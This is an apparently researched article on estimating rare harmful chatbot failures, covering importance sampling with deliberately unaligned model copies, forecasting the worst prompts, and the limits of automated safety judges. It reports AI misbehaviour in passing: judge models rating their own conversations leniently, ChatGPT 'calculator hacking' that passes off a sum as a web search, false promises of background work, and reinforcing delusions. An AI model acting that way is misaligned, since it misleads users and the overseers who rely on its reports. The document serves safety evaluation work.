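The developer makes an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives reply x, and q(x) the probability that the copy gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 if it does not. After drawing k replies from the copy, the developer estimates the original model's failure rate as

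(1/k) × the sum of [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ) over all k replies.

The ratio p/q is the *importance weight*. Sampling from the copy changes how often each reply appears by a factor of q/p, and multiplying by the weight reverses this change. Suppose the copy produces 500 replies, 150 of them harmful, and the harmful ones have an average weight of 1/3,000. The estimated rate of harmful replies is (150/3,000)/500, or one in 10,000. If the developer had drawn the 500 replies from the original model, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

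Over many repetitions, the average of these estimates is correct for any copy that has some chance of producing every harmful reply the original could produce. The choice of copy affects how much the estimates vary. An ideal copy would give only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so one reply would be enough to measure it. But building that copy would require already knowing which replies are harmful and how likely the original is to give each one.

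Angell and colleagues approximated the ideal copy by altering the internal workings of five small open models so that they refused less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies but also makes the weights more uneven. To limit the unevenness, they could blend the copy's word probabilities with the original's, or let the copy write only the start of a reply and have the original finish it. They chose the settings using a tenth of the test requests, then applied them to the full set.

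Angell and colleagues' estimates, based on 1,000 replies per request from the copy, generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, which they tested with harmless but leading questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

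The direct counts were too small to check the lowest estimates, and the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. Estimates far below one in 10,000, such as the one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4, therefore lack independent confirmation.

#### Why outside testers can't use it

Calculating the weight requires the probability of the exact reply under both models, which the developer gets by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Making the copy in this way also requires the model's internal parameters. Someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account sees only the finished text, so they can't calculate p(x) or build the copy. The developer can do both, as can anyone who studies a model with published parameters.

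#### Longer conversations

Angell and colleagues tested only single messages, but they give a formula for whole conversations. A simulated user talks to the altered copy, and the weight is the product of p/q over all the chatbot's replies. The simulated user's probabilities cancel out because, after the same conversation so far, it is equally likely to give any particular response whether it is talking to the copy or the original.

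The difficulty is that small differences multiply. If the copy's probability for each token differs from the original's by 5%, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of more than two million within 300 tokens. A conversation of 20 turns can contain thousands of tokens. The developer could perhaps let the copy write only one reply and the original write the rest, but this would help only if the developer knew which reply was likely to matter.

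### When the copy fails in different ways

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls the cause *under-coverage*, meaning that the copy rarely produces some of the original's failures.

Suppose a chatbot fails suicidal users in two equally common ways, by agreeing that their situation is hopeless and by advising them to hide their feelings from their family. The altered copy makes the first failure constantly and the second almost never. A batch of 500 of its replies will probably contain only the first kind of failure, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. Occasionally a batch will include a failure of the second kind, whose enormous weight will push the estimate far too high. The estimates average out to the true rate over many batches, but the developer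 has only one batch.

The usual check is the *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It falls when a few replies carry most of the weight. However, as Yang and colleagues point out, it can't reveal a kind of failure absent from the sample, because such a failure contributes no weight. It can therefore be high even when half the failures are missing.

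Reichherzer and colleagues measured the effect of under-coverage on a set of programming tasks that a model could get wrong in several ways. For each task, they counted the model's failures directly, which took a lot of computation, and compared them with the failures that an altered model produced. In one case, the altered model produced none of the faulty programs found in the direct count, and two reweighted estimates were about 77 and 62 times too low. In another case with no overlap, one estimate was 11 times too high. In the seven cases where the altered model reproduced at least 90% of the original's failures, every reweighted estimate was within a factor of 1.6 of the direct count. A developer who needs importance sampling has no direct count, and so can't tell how well the altered model covers the original's failures.

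Tuning the copy is also difficult. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tried the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run. For requests in three categories of harm, the average estimate from five runs differed from the direct count by 31%, 44% and 129%. In two categories, the copy meant to be less safe gave harmful answers less often than the original, which suggests poor tuning. This is a weak test of the method on rare failures, because the true rates ranged from one in 400 to one in 26, common enough to count directly.

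#### Alternatives to the copy

Liu and colleagues propose a method that samples only from the original model. The model writes many replies in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method duplicates unfinished replies of kinds that look more likely to end in failure, drops some of the others, and redistributes the replies' weights so that the total stays the same. On the three categories above, its errors were 14%, 16% and 26%. It still needs access to the model's internals to group the unfinished replies.

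This approach has one clear advantage for a test that runs for months. Clinicians may widen the definition of a harmful reply after seeing the first results, and a copy built around the old definition may hardly ever produce the newly added kind. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story until toxic stories were about seven times as common, then estimated the new rate from the old samples. The two methods that rely on an altered sampling distribution were off by 58% and 61%, while versions of the researchers' own method were off by between 1% and 14%.

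*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) avoids an altered copy in another way. Its program repeatedly cuts a text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the change so that the texts drift towards the rare behaviour. The researchers demonstrated it on a very small model that writes children's stories, with hard-to-read text as the rare behaviour. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

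The method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the failure to build and tune the copy, and examples of a very rare failure are hard to get. Yang and colleagues instead train the copy with a signal that rises gradually as the text gets closer to the failure, so training can begin before any failure has occurred. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included.

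Those events were appearances of a chosen word in text from two small models. Yang and colleagues picked them because they could calculate the true probabilities. Confirming a rate of one in a billion to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion runs. The training signal was the word's probability at each step. A developer would have to design a signal for a failure like reinforcing a delusion, and a poor one could lead the copy towards only the most obvious failures.

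### Measuring common failures and extending the line

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate*, the method that Reichherzer and colleagues published in October 2026, instead uses two versions of the model that a developer usually has, one from before its latest safety training and one from after. It assumes that if the training made a failure rarer, then undoing the training and continuing in the same direction should make the failure common.

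They describe this with a scale where the safer version is at −1 and the earlier version is at 0. Positive numbers represent blends that exaggerate the difference between the two. Over part of the scale, the logarithm of the failure rate tends to rise in a nearly straight line, which the method uses in three steps.

1. *Amplify.* Combine the token probabilities of the two versions to create blends further and further along the scale.
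2. *Locate.* Find a blend that fails often but not so often that the line has begun to flatten. The program does this from how far the probabilities have shifted, so nobody has to judge any replies yet.
3. *Estimate.* Generate about 1,000 replies from that blend, judge them, and calculate the failure rate and the slope of the line from the same replies.

The third step is the main novelty. An earlier method fitted the line to judged samples from several blends, but Reichherzer and colleagues get the slope from a single blend. They calculate how quickly the probability of each failed reply changes along the scale, then average the results.

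If P is the failure rate at position α and s is the slope, the estimated rate at another position β is

P × exp[(β − α) × s].

In their main example, the insecure password code mentioned earlier, the chosen blend was at 4.5 and failed in 124 of 1,024 replies, or 12%. The safer model, at −1, is 5.5 units away. With an invented slope of 1.5, its failure rate would be 0.12 × exp(−8.25), or about 32 per million. Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimate over that distance. For example, a slope 10% steeper would give about 14 per million.

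Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. On the programming tasks with several kinds of failure, the worst estimates were about five times too high and eight times too low. Extending the line avoided importance sampling's largest errors on those tasks, because the slope can be about right even if the blend misses some kinds of failure. When the blend reproduced nearly all of them, importance sampling was usually more accurate. Both estimates can come from the same judged replies, so Reichherzer and colleagues report the one from extending the line and use importance sampling as a check. A large gap between the two suggests that at least one is wrong, but agreement does not prove that both are right.

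The method would give a wrong estimate if the line curved between the blend and the safer model. It tends to overestimate when the blend already fails most of the time, because the line is flatter there. It also cannot amplify failures if the training did not change the failure rate. So far the evidence comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code that a program can grade. In a long conversation about despair, the two versions can differ in many more ways, most of which may be unrelated to the failure.

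### Forecasting the most dangerous messages

The methods that alter the model estimate how often it fails on given messages. An operator also needs to know about untested messages. For example, if a test covers 1,000 messages and the service will receive 100,000, the operator needs to know how dangerous the worst of the 100,000 will be.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a particular message draws out the harmful behaviour. Measuring it for every test message gives more information than a list of passes.

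They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score increases with p. It is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%. The conversion stretches out the very small probabilities so that a simple curve can describe the most dangerous messages.

That curve comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. The largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how language models improve during training. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the share of messages that score above ψ is close to a straight line for high scores:

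log(share above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 messages, the highest score corresponds to a share of 1/1,000, the second highest to 2/1,000, and so on.

To make a forecast, let Q be the score that only one message in n exceeds. The share above Q is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, this gives

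Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The equation printed in the paper has log n − b in the brackets, which appears to be a slip because it doesn't follow from the previous line. The score Q converts back to a probability as exp(−exp(−Q)). With a = −3 and b = −11, the results are as follows.

| Number of messages (n) | Score that one message in n exceeds | Elicitation probability at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.36 | 2% |
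| 10,000 | −0.60 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 43% |

In this example, the worst message in a test of 1,000 would usually draw a safe reply, but the worst of 100,000 would draw a harmful one almost half the time. The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the line passed through the same point at 1,000 messages, a slope of −2 would raise the figure for 100,000 to 68%, and a slope of −4 would lower it to 29%.

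#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all since replaced. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 messages to forecast for 90,000.

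The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. In most of these errors, the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

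Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without generating any replies. Encouragement of suicide has no fixed wording, so a developer would have to sample many replies to each message and judge them. Jones and colleagues tried a smaller version of this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 messages and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst message were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but these messages were much more likely to produce the output being tested for than those in the main test.

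They suggested importance sampling as a way to measure the probabilities with less compute. Angell and colleagues later used it for 7,725 reworded harmful requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict how likely the rest were to include one above a given level of danger, and the predictions were close.

The method assumes that the messages used to make the forecast come from the same source as the messages the forecast covers, as they did in both studies. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. A small group of unusual users could violate both assumptions. Suppose that one user in 50,000 writes in a way that makes the chatbot fail almost every time. There would be about two such users among 100,000, but a test of 1,000 messages from different users has a 98% chance of including none of them, in which case the fitted line would not reflect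 them.

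## How can a flagged failure be trusted when real failures are rare?

If one conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, even an accurate automated judge will usually raise many more false alarms than correct ones, so a flag alone is weak evidence. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, and testing mainly dangerous situations reduces how many there are. Neither step finds the failures the judge missed, and clinicians often disagree about which replies are unsafe.

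### Why most flags are false

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations it doesn't flag. Suppose 100,000 conversations contain 10 real failures, and a judge has 100% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity. It flags all 10 failures, but also 0.8% of the 99,990 harmless conversations, or about 800, so only about one in 80 flagged conversations is a real failure.

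OpenAI described the same problem when it estimated how many ChatGPT users were in crisis. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

For half of the flags to be real, the judge could wrongly flag at most one harmless conversation in 10,000, which is a specificity of 99.99%. To show that a judge is this good, by the rule of three, people would have to check 30,000 harmless transcripts and find that the judge had flagged none of them.

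Some real judges are far less specific than the invented one. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used GPT-5.4-nano to flag medical answers that were too confident for the evidence given. Three doctors reviewed samples of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Measured against the doctors' reviews, the judge had 100% sensitivity and 55% specificity. A judge with that specificity would wrongly flag about 45,000 of the 100,000 conversations.

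#### Enrichment and human review

Suppose the 100,000 conversations include 1,000 with a user in crisis, and all 10 failures occur in those 1,000. If the operator simulates only the crisis conversations, the invented judge raises about 8 false flags instead of 800. The table also shows what happens if people review the flags, assuming each reviewer confirms 95% of real failures and rejects 95% of false flags.

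| Stage | Real failures | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, all 100,000 conversations | 10 | 800 | 1.2% |
| After one human review | 9.5 | 40 | 19% |
| After a second, independent review | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| Judge alone, 1,000 crisis conversations | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| After one human review | 9.5 | 0.4 | 96% |

Without enrichment, even a careful reviewer forwards four false alarms for every real failure. The first review would also take 135 hours at ten minutes per transcript.

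The table's figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, a judge probably flags a larger share of safe replies by mistake in crisis conversations, because a safe reply to a suicidal user is harder to tell from an unsafe one than a recipe is. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies (95% specificity), it alone would raise about 50 false flags in the crisis conversations, and only 17% of its flags would be real. Second, two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the same ambiguous replies may mislead both.

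### Failures the judge misses

Reviewing flags does not find the failures that the judge missed. If the judge's sensitivity is 80%, the count of confirmed failures will be a fifth too low on average.

Missed failures also weaken the rule of three. When the true failure rate is p and the sensitivity is s, each conversation has a probability of p × s of containing a failure that the judge flags. If n conversations produce no flags, the rule of three limits p × s to about 3/n, so the limit on p itself is

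3/(n × s).

The human validation of VERA-MH, the suicide-risk evaluation, gives a realistic value for s. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, JMIR AI, 2026) compared four judge models with the majority verdict of three clinicians. The judges recognised between 77% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 85% (GPT-5.2) of the behaviour that the clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm. With a sensitivity of 77%, 30,000 conversations without a flag limit the failure rate to about 130 per million instead of 100. The operator would need about 39,000 unflagged conversations to get back to 100.

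That adjustment is small, but it assumes that the judge is equally good at spotting every kind of failure. Individual clinicians gave 322 ratings of high potential for harm. Of these, 144 were for not checking whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe, and only one was for validating the user too much. The 77% is therefore very weak evidence about whether a judge would notice a chatbot agreeing that life is not worth living. If the judge misses a certain kind of failure every time, no number of unflagged conversations can establish an upper limit on how often it happens.

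To measure what share of failures the judge catches, people can read a sample chosen to contain enough of them. This is more efficient than reading unflagged transcripts at random. If people read 1,000 random unflagged transcripts and find no failures, up to 0.3% of the rest could still contain one, which is about 300 in 100,000. Afrasyab chose 72 answers for an enriched sample by how incomplete the question was and which instructions the model had received, without looking at the judge's verdicts. Choosing by verdict might have kept the failures the judge tended to miss from reaching the doctors.

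An operator can also lower the threshold for a flag, so that the judge misses fewer failures but people review more replies. This works only if the judge's scores separate good replies from bad ones. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether judges could recognise incomplete medical answers. Their scores barely separated these from complete answers, and clinicians would have had to review more than 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

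### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

If an operator knows how often the judge errs, it seems possible to correct the failure rate without reviewing any flags. The judge flags real failures at a rate equal to its sensitivity and harmless conversations at a rate of 1 − specificity, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

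true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges and derives confidence intervals that include the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

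In the first example, the judge flagged 810 of 100,000 conversations. The formula gives a failure rate of (0.0081 − 0.008)/0.992, or about one in 10,000, which is correct. But the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so the result is sensitive to small changes in specificity. The same 810 flags would imply 111 failures if the specificity were 99.3% instead of 99.2%, and −91 if it were 99.1%.

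Even knowing the specificity exactly would not help much, because the number of false flags varies by chance between batches of 100,000 conversations. The standard deviation is about 28, nearly three times the number of real failures in a batch. Measuring the failure rate with a relative standard error of 20% would therefore take about 20 million conversations, compared with 250,000 for a perfect judge. Measuring the specificity precisely enough would take roughly another 20 million harmless conversations, all checked by people.

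The correction is therefore unstable whenever the false-positive rate is well above the true failure rate. It can even produce a negative failure rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula with a judge whose specificity was 96.8%, and set the estimate to zero whenever the judge flagged fewer than 3.2% of cases. A zero obtained this way means that false alarms alone could account for the flags, though a few could still be real failures.

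Afrasyab's figures also show that a judge's accuracy can differ from one set of answers to another. The judge flagged 49.3% of answers when the models had ordinary instructions and 24.7% when they had to list missing evidence first. With the doctors' figures for sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives true rates of about 8% and −37%, and a negative rate is impossible. If the judge catches every failure, a flag rate of 24.7% requires a specificity of at least 75% on those answers. The judge was probably better at passing answers that openly stated their uncertainty. Afrasyab treats the judge's results as evidence of the direction of the change, not of the actual rates. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also found an improvement, but of 13.1 percentage points instead of 24.7.

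An operator might measure a judge's accuracy on one version of a chatbot and reuse the figures to correct results for the next. Lee and colleagues show that this correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition on exam questions. For biology, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for answers from one model but only 1.09 for answers from another. The correction formula divides by that sum minus one, so in the second case it multiplies any error by more than ten. In one comparison, reusing the error rates made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval did not contain the true value.

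For rare failures, it is safer to have people review every flag, count the confirmed failures, and divide that count by the detector's sensitivity. A higher false-positive rate then gives the reviewers more work but barely changes the estimate, if the reviewers make few mistakes.

#### Tests that allow for an imperfect judge

Sometimes an operator only needs to show that the failure rate is below a set limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid* (2026). It uses a small set of human labels and a large set of judge labels.

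1. People label the small set, and the operator uses it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate.
2. The operator converts the limit on real failures into a limit on flags. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 and the judge in the first example, this is 0.8% + 0.992 × 0.01%, or about 0.81%.
3. The operator lowers that limit by a margin that allows for chance variation in both sets. The fewer human labels there are, the larger the margin.
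4. The chatbot passes if the judge's flag rate on the large set is below the lowered limit.

With large enough samples, this keeps the chance of passing an unsafe chatbot close to 5%, or whatever level the operator chooses. But the flag rate would be 0.80% for a chatbot that never fails and 0.81% for one at the limit. The margin in step 3 would normally be much larger than this gap, so even a chatbot that never fails would rarely pass.

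Feng and colleagues also worked out when their test is more powerful than one that uses the human labels alone. For a judge with perfect sensitivity and a chatbot whose failure rate is close to the limit, this roughly requires the judge's false-positive rate to be lower than the failure rate, but in this example it is 80 times higher. Their main simulation was a much easier case, with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They warn that their approximations may lose accuracy when failures are rare, and that the method doesn't yet handle disagreement among the human labelers.

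### How well judges match clinicians

For SIM-VAIL, the framework with 30 simulated users, 27 doctors rated how unsafe chatbot replies were on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, each a single user message and the chatbot's reply. The doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's, and at 0.41 with those of other doctors who rated the same exchange. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* concludes that the judge's ratings were at least as reliable as another clinician's.

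That conclusion is reasonable for ranking replies, but it doesn't show that the judge can find rare failures. The researchers chose similar numbers of exchanges at each of the judge's ten score levels. In ordinary traffic almost every reply would be safe, so the correlation would probably be lower. They also subtracted each doctor's average rating before calculating the correlations. This removes differences in strictness, which matter when an operator has to decide whether a reply counts as a failure. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist.

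The researchers also compared the judge's scores for whole conversations with a psychiatrist's, and the agreement was much stronger (0.73, where 1 means identical scores). However, the psychiatrist was the study's lead author. In another check, four of the tested chatbots also served as judges, and each tended to score its own conversations as less concerning than the other judges did. An operator should therefore avoid using the same model as both target and judge.

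Agreement was higher in the VERA-MH validation by Bentley and colleagues. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians per conversation. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their majority verdict and GPT-4o as the judge. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH. They trained together on the rubric and received feedback between batches, so outside clinicians might agree less.

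Even these clinicians gave different ratings about a quarter of the time. The most common disagreement was also the most serious kind, in which one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm".

A judge and a clinician can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, when both called a medical answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases. A reviewer who only confirms a flag may therefore have a different problem in mind from the one the judge identified.

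### What counts as a real failure

Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated only if each conversation has a true label, which in practice comes from clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists who had trained together for 90 minutes to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts.

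Much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists consistently applying different standards. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 for respecting the limits of an AI, because the chatbots rarely reminded users that a chatbot is not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a chatbot to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy. Averaging their ratings gives a score that neither would defend, and recruiting more psychiatrists would not settle which standard is right.

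Agreement seems to depend heavily on what raters are asked. The VERA-MH clinicians answered specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, while Jafari's team asked for broad ratings on five-point scales. Even clinicians who agree that a chatbot didn't ask about suicidal thoughts may disagree about how dangerous the omission was. The clinicians who tested the rubric for *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots that talk with adolescents, concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective.

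Human labeling errors also create a base-rate problem. If a panel of clinicians wrongly labels 1% of harmless conversations as failures, it will report about 1,000 false failures in 100,000 conversations that contain only 10 real ones. To make a claim about rare failures, an operator needs a definition narrow enough that nearly all clinicians would apply it the same way, such as a reply that tells a suicidal person to go ahead. Disputed replies can still be important, but they belong in a separate count, reported with the number of clinicians who objected.

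### When rewording the rubric changes the verdict

A judge may give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tested a Llama-3.3-70B judge that returned identical verdicts in three runs. It marked 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, though all 65 already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55 replies.

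Verdicts can also depend on how the rules are worded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a safety policy and then reworded versions that three people had all certified as equivalent. The judges scored records of AI agents carrying out tasks, not chatbot conversations. The researchers first ran each judge repeatedly on the original policy to measure how often its verdict changed without any rewording.

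For three of the four small models tested, rewording the policy changed more verdicts than rerunning the judge with the same wording. Reordering clauses and switching between active and passive voice changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, and moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Depending on the model, 18% to 43% of all the changes occurred in clear cases under equivalent wording. A deliberately more lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were not ignoring the policy.

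A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdict no more often when its instructions were reworded than when they were repeated exactly, but two runs with the same instructions disagreed about 6% of the time. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary chatbot traffic, because many of the test cases were ambiguous by design. SIM-VAIL's scores for whole conversations also barely changed when the researchers paraphrased its rubric.

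When failures are rare, though, very small changes in the judge's accuracy matter. If an edit to the rubric lowered the judge's specificity from 99.2% to 99.1%, it would add 100 false flags per 100,000 conversations, ten times the number of real failures in the first example. An operator who saw only the number of flags could conclude that the chatbot had become more dangerous. The operator could find out whether the judge had changed instead by scoring a fixed set of old transcripts with both versions of the rubric.

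### Failures that no rubric names

A rubric can only cover failures that someone thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a more open-ended search that OpenAI tried on real ChatGPT conversations. A judge model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused it, without being told which failures to expect. The system groups the judge's answers to find recurring problems.

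In one conversation the search found, ChatGPT did not check what the user wanted before writing code that deleted whole spreadsheet rows, and the user lost data. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. The search also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In a separate test on conversations with known problems, newer judge models found more of the real failures, and GPT-5 did better than the older o3 and o1.

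Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Worsening mood is a useful hint about where to look, but it helps little in finding very rare failures. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, doubling that rate still means reading about 50,000 conversations to find each example.

A user's mood is also a poor guide to some of the worst harms. A manic user may grow happier as a chatbot agrees that he has special powers, and a lonely user may be pleased to hear that nobody else understands her. An operator could instead give a judge the whole transcript and ask what a clinician might object to, whether or not the user seemed upset. Many of the answers would be wrong, but false alarms do less damage here because the aim is to find new kinds of failure rather than measure a rate. Once clinicians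 have confirmed a new kind and added it to the rubric, the operator can rescore the stored transcripts to see whether it occurred before.

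## Do simulated conversations predict what happens with real users?

Simulations that reuse real people's messages predict real failure rates fairly well. When OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations with new models, half of its forecasts came within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, although one was 21 times too low. The evidence for simulations with invented users is weaker. In a large medical experiment, simulated users did better than real people with the same chatbots, and their results barely predicted which cases real people would get wrong. No published study appears to have compared simulated and real users on how often chatbots give dangerous replies to people in crisis.

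### Replaying real conversations

In a paper of July 2026, Williams and colleagues call OpenAI's method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
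4. Fix the judge's instructions for each tracked kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Every user message in this method comes from a real person, with that person's spelling, mood and purpose. The method's success therefore shows that realistic messages lead to useful forecasts, but not that a language model can write such messages.

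A replay also covers only one reply. The real user's next message responded to the old model, so continuing the conversation would require inventing the user's messages. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. This result may not hold for harms that build up slowly, because the judge scored only the final reply.

### How accurate the forecasts were

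The 1.3 million conversations in the study date from August 2025 to March 2026. The team forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from unsafe help with self-harm to lying about the results of a web search. It filed its first forecasts before the release, then improved the method and filed new ones on 20 April 2026. GPT-5.4 was in public use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

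Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is possible without simulation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecasts and the real rates. Using the real rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, as the forecast gives about 0.87.

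The team's own test had a similar result. In 11 of 20 categories, its replay forecasts were more accurate than assuming the old rate would hold, but they were no better on average (p = 0.66). The replay was more useful when rates changed substantially, coming closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (92%) across three releases, counting a change as large if the rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. When small changes are included, it got 20 of 27 right, compared with 16 for OpenAI's set of deliberately hard prompts. None of the large changes concerned self-harm, because that rate never moved enough to count.

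The table shows the three categories closest to the harms that continuous simulation is meant to find, along with the worst forecast. All figures are flagged replies per 100,000.

| | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
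| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In all four rows, the previous model's rate was closer to the actual rate than the forecast was. The forecast for emotional dependence was a third of the actual rate. An operator who relied on it would have expected the rate to fall slightly, but it more than doubled.

*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser tool to do a sum while presenting it as a search. The forecast for it was 21 times too low, apparently because the replay differed technically from the live service. The team checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own real conversations with GPT-5.4, which kept the model and users the same, and the largest errors remained. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was the software it used to generate the replies, and says it has since fixed this.

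The method did better at discovering calculator hacking than at measuring it. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search in step 3 would have found it before the model was released. Williams and colleagues consider this limited evidence because it involves only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

The same judge, GPT-5 Thinking, produced both the forecasts and the later measurements. If it misses a certain kind of failure both times, the forecast still looks accurate. The self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 also counts replies the judge flagged, and most of those could be false alarms.

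The sample also excludes users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's history. People may well prefer to opt out of training or use Temporary Chats when they talk about suicide, so the real rates could differ from those in the table.

### Harms too rare for a replay

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones (1 − 0.9999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends red teaming and targeted tests for rarer failures.

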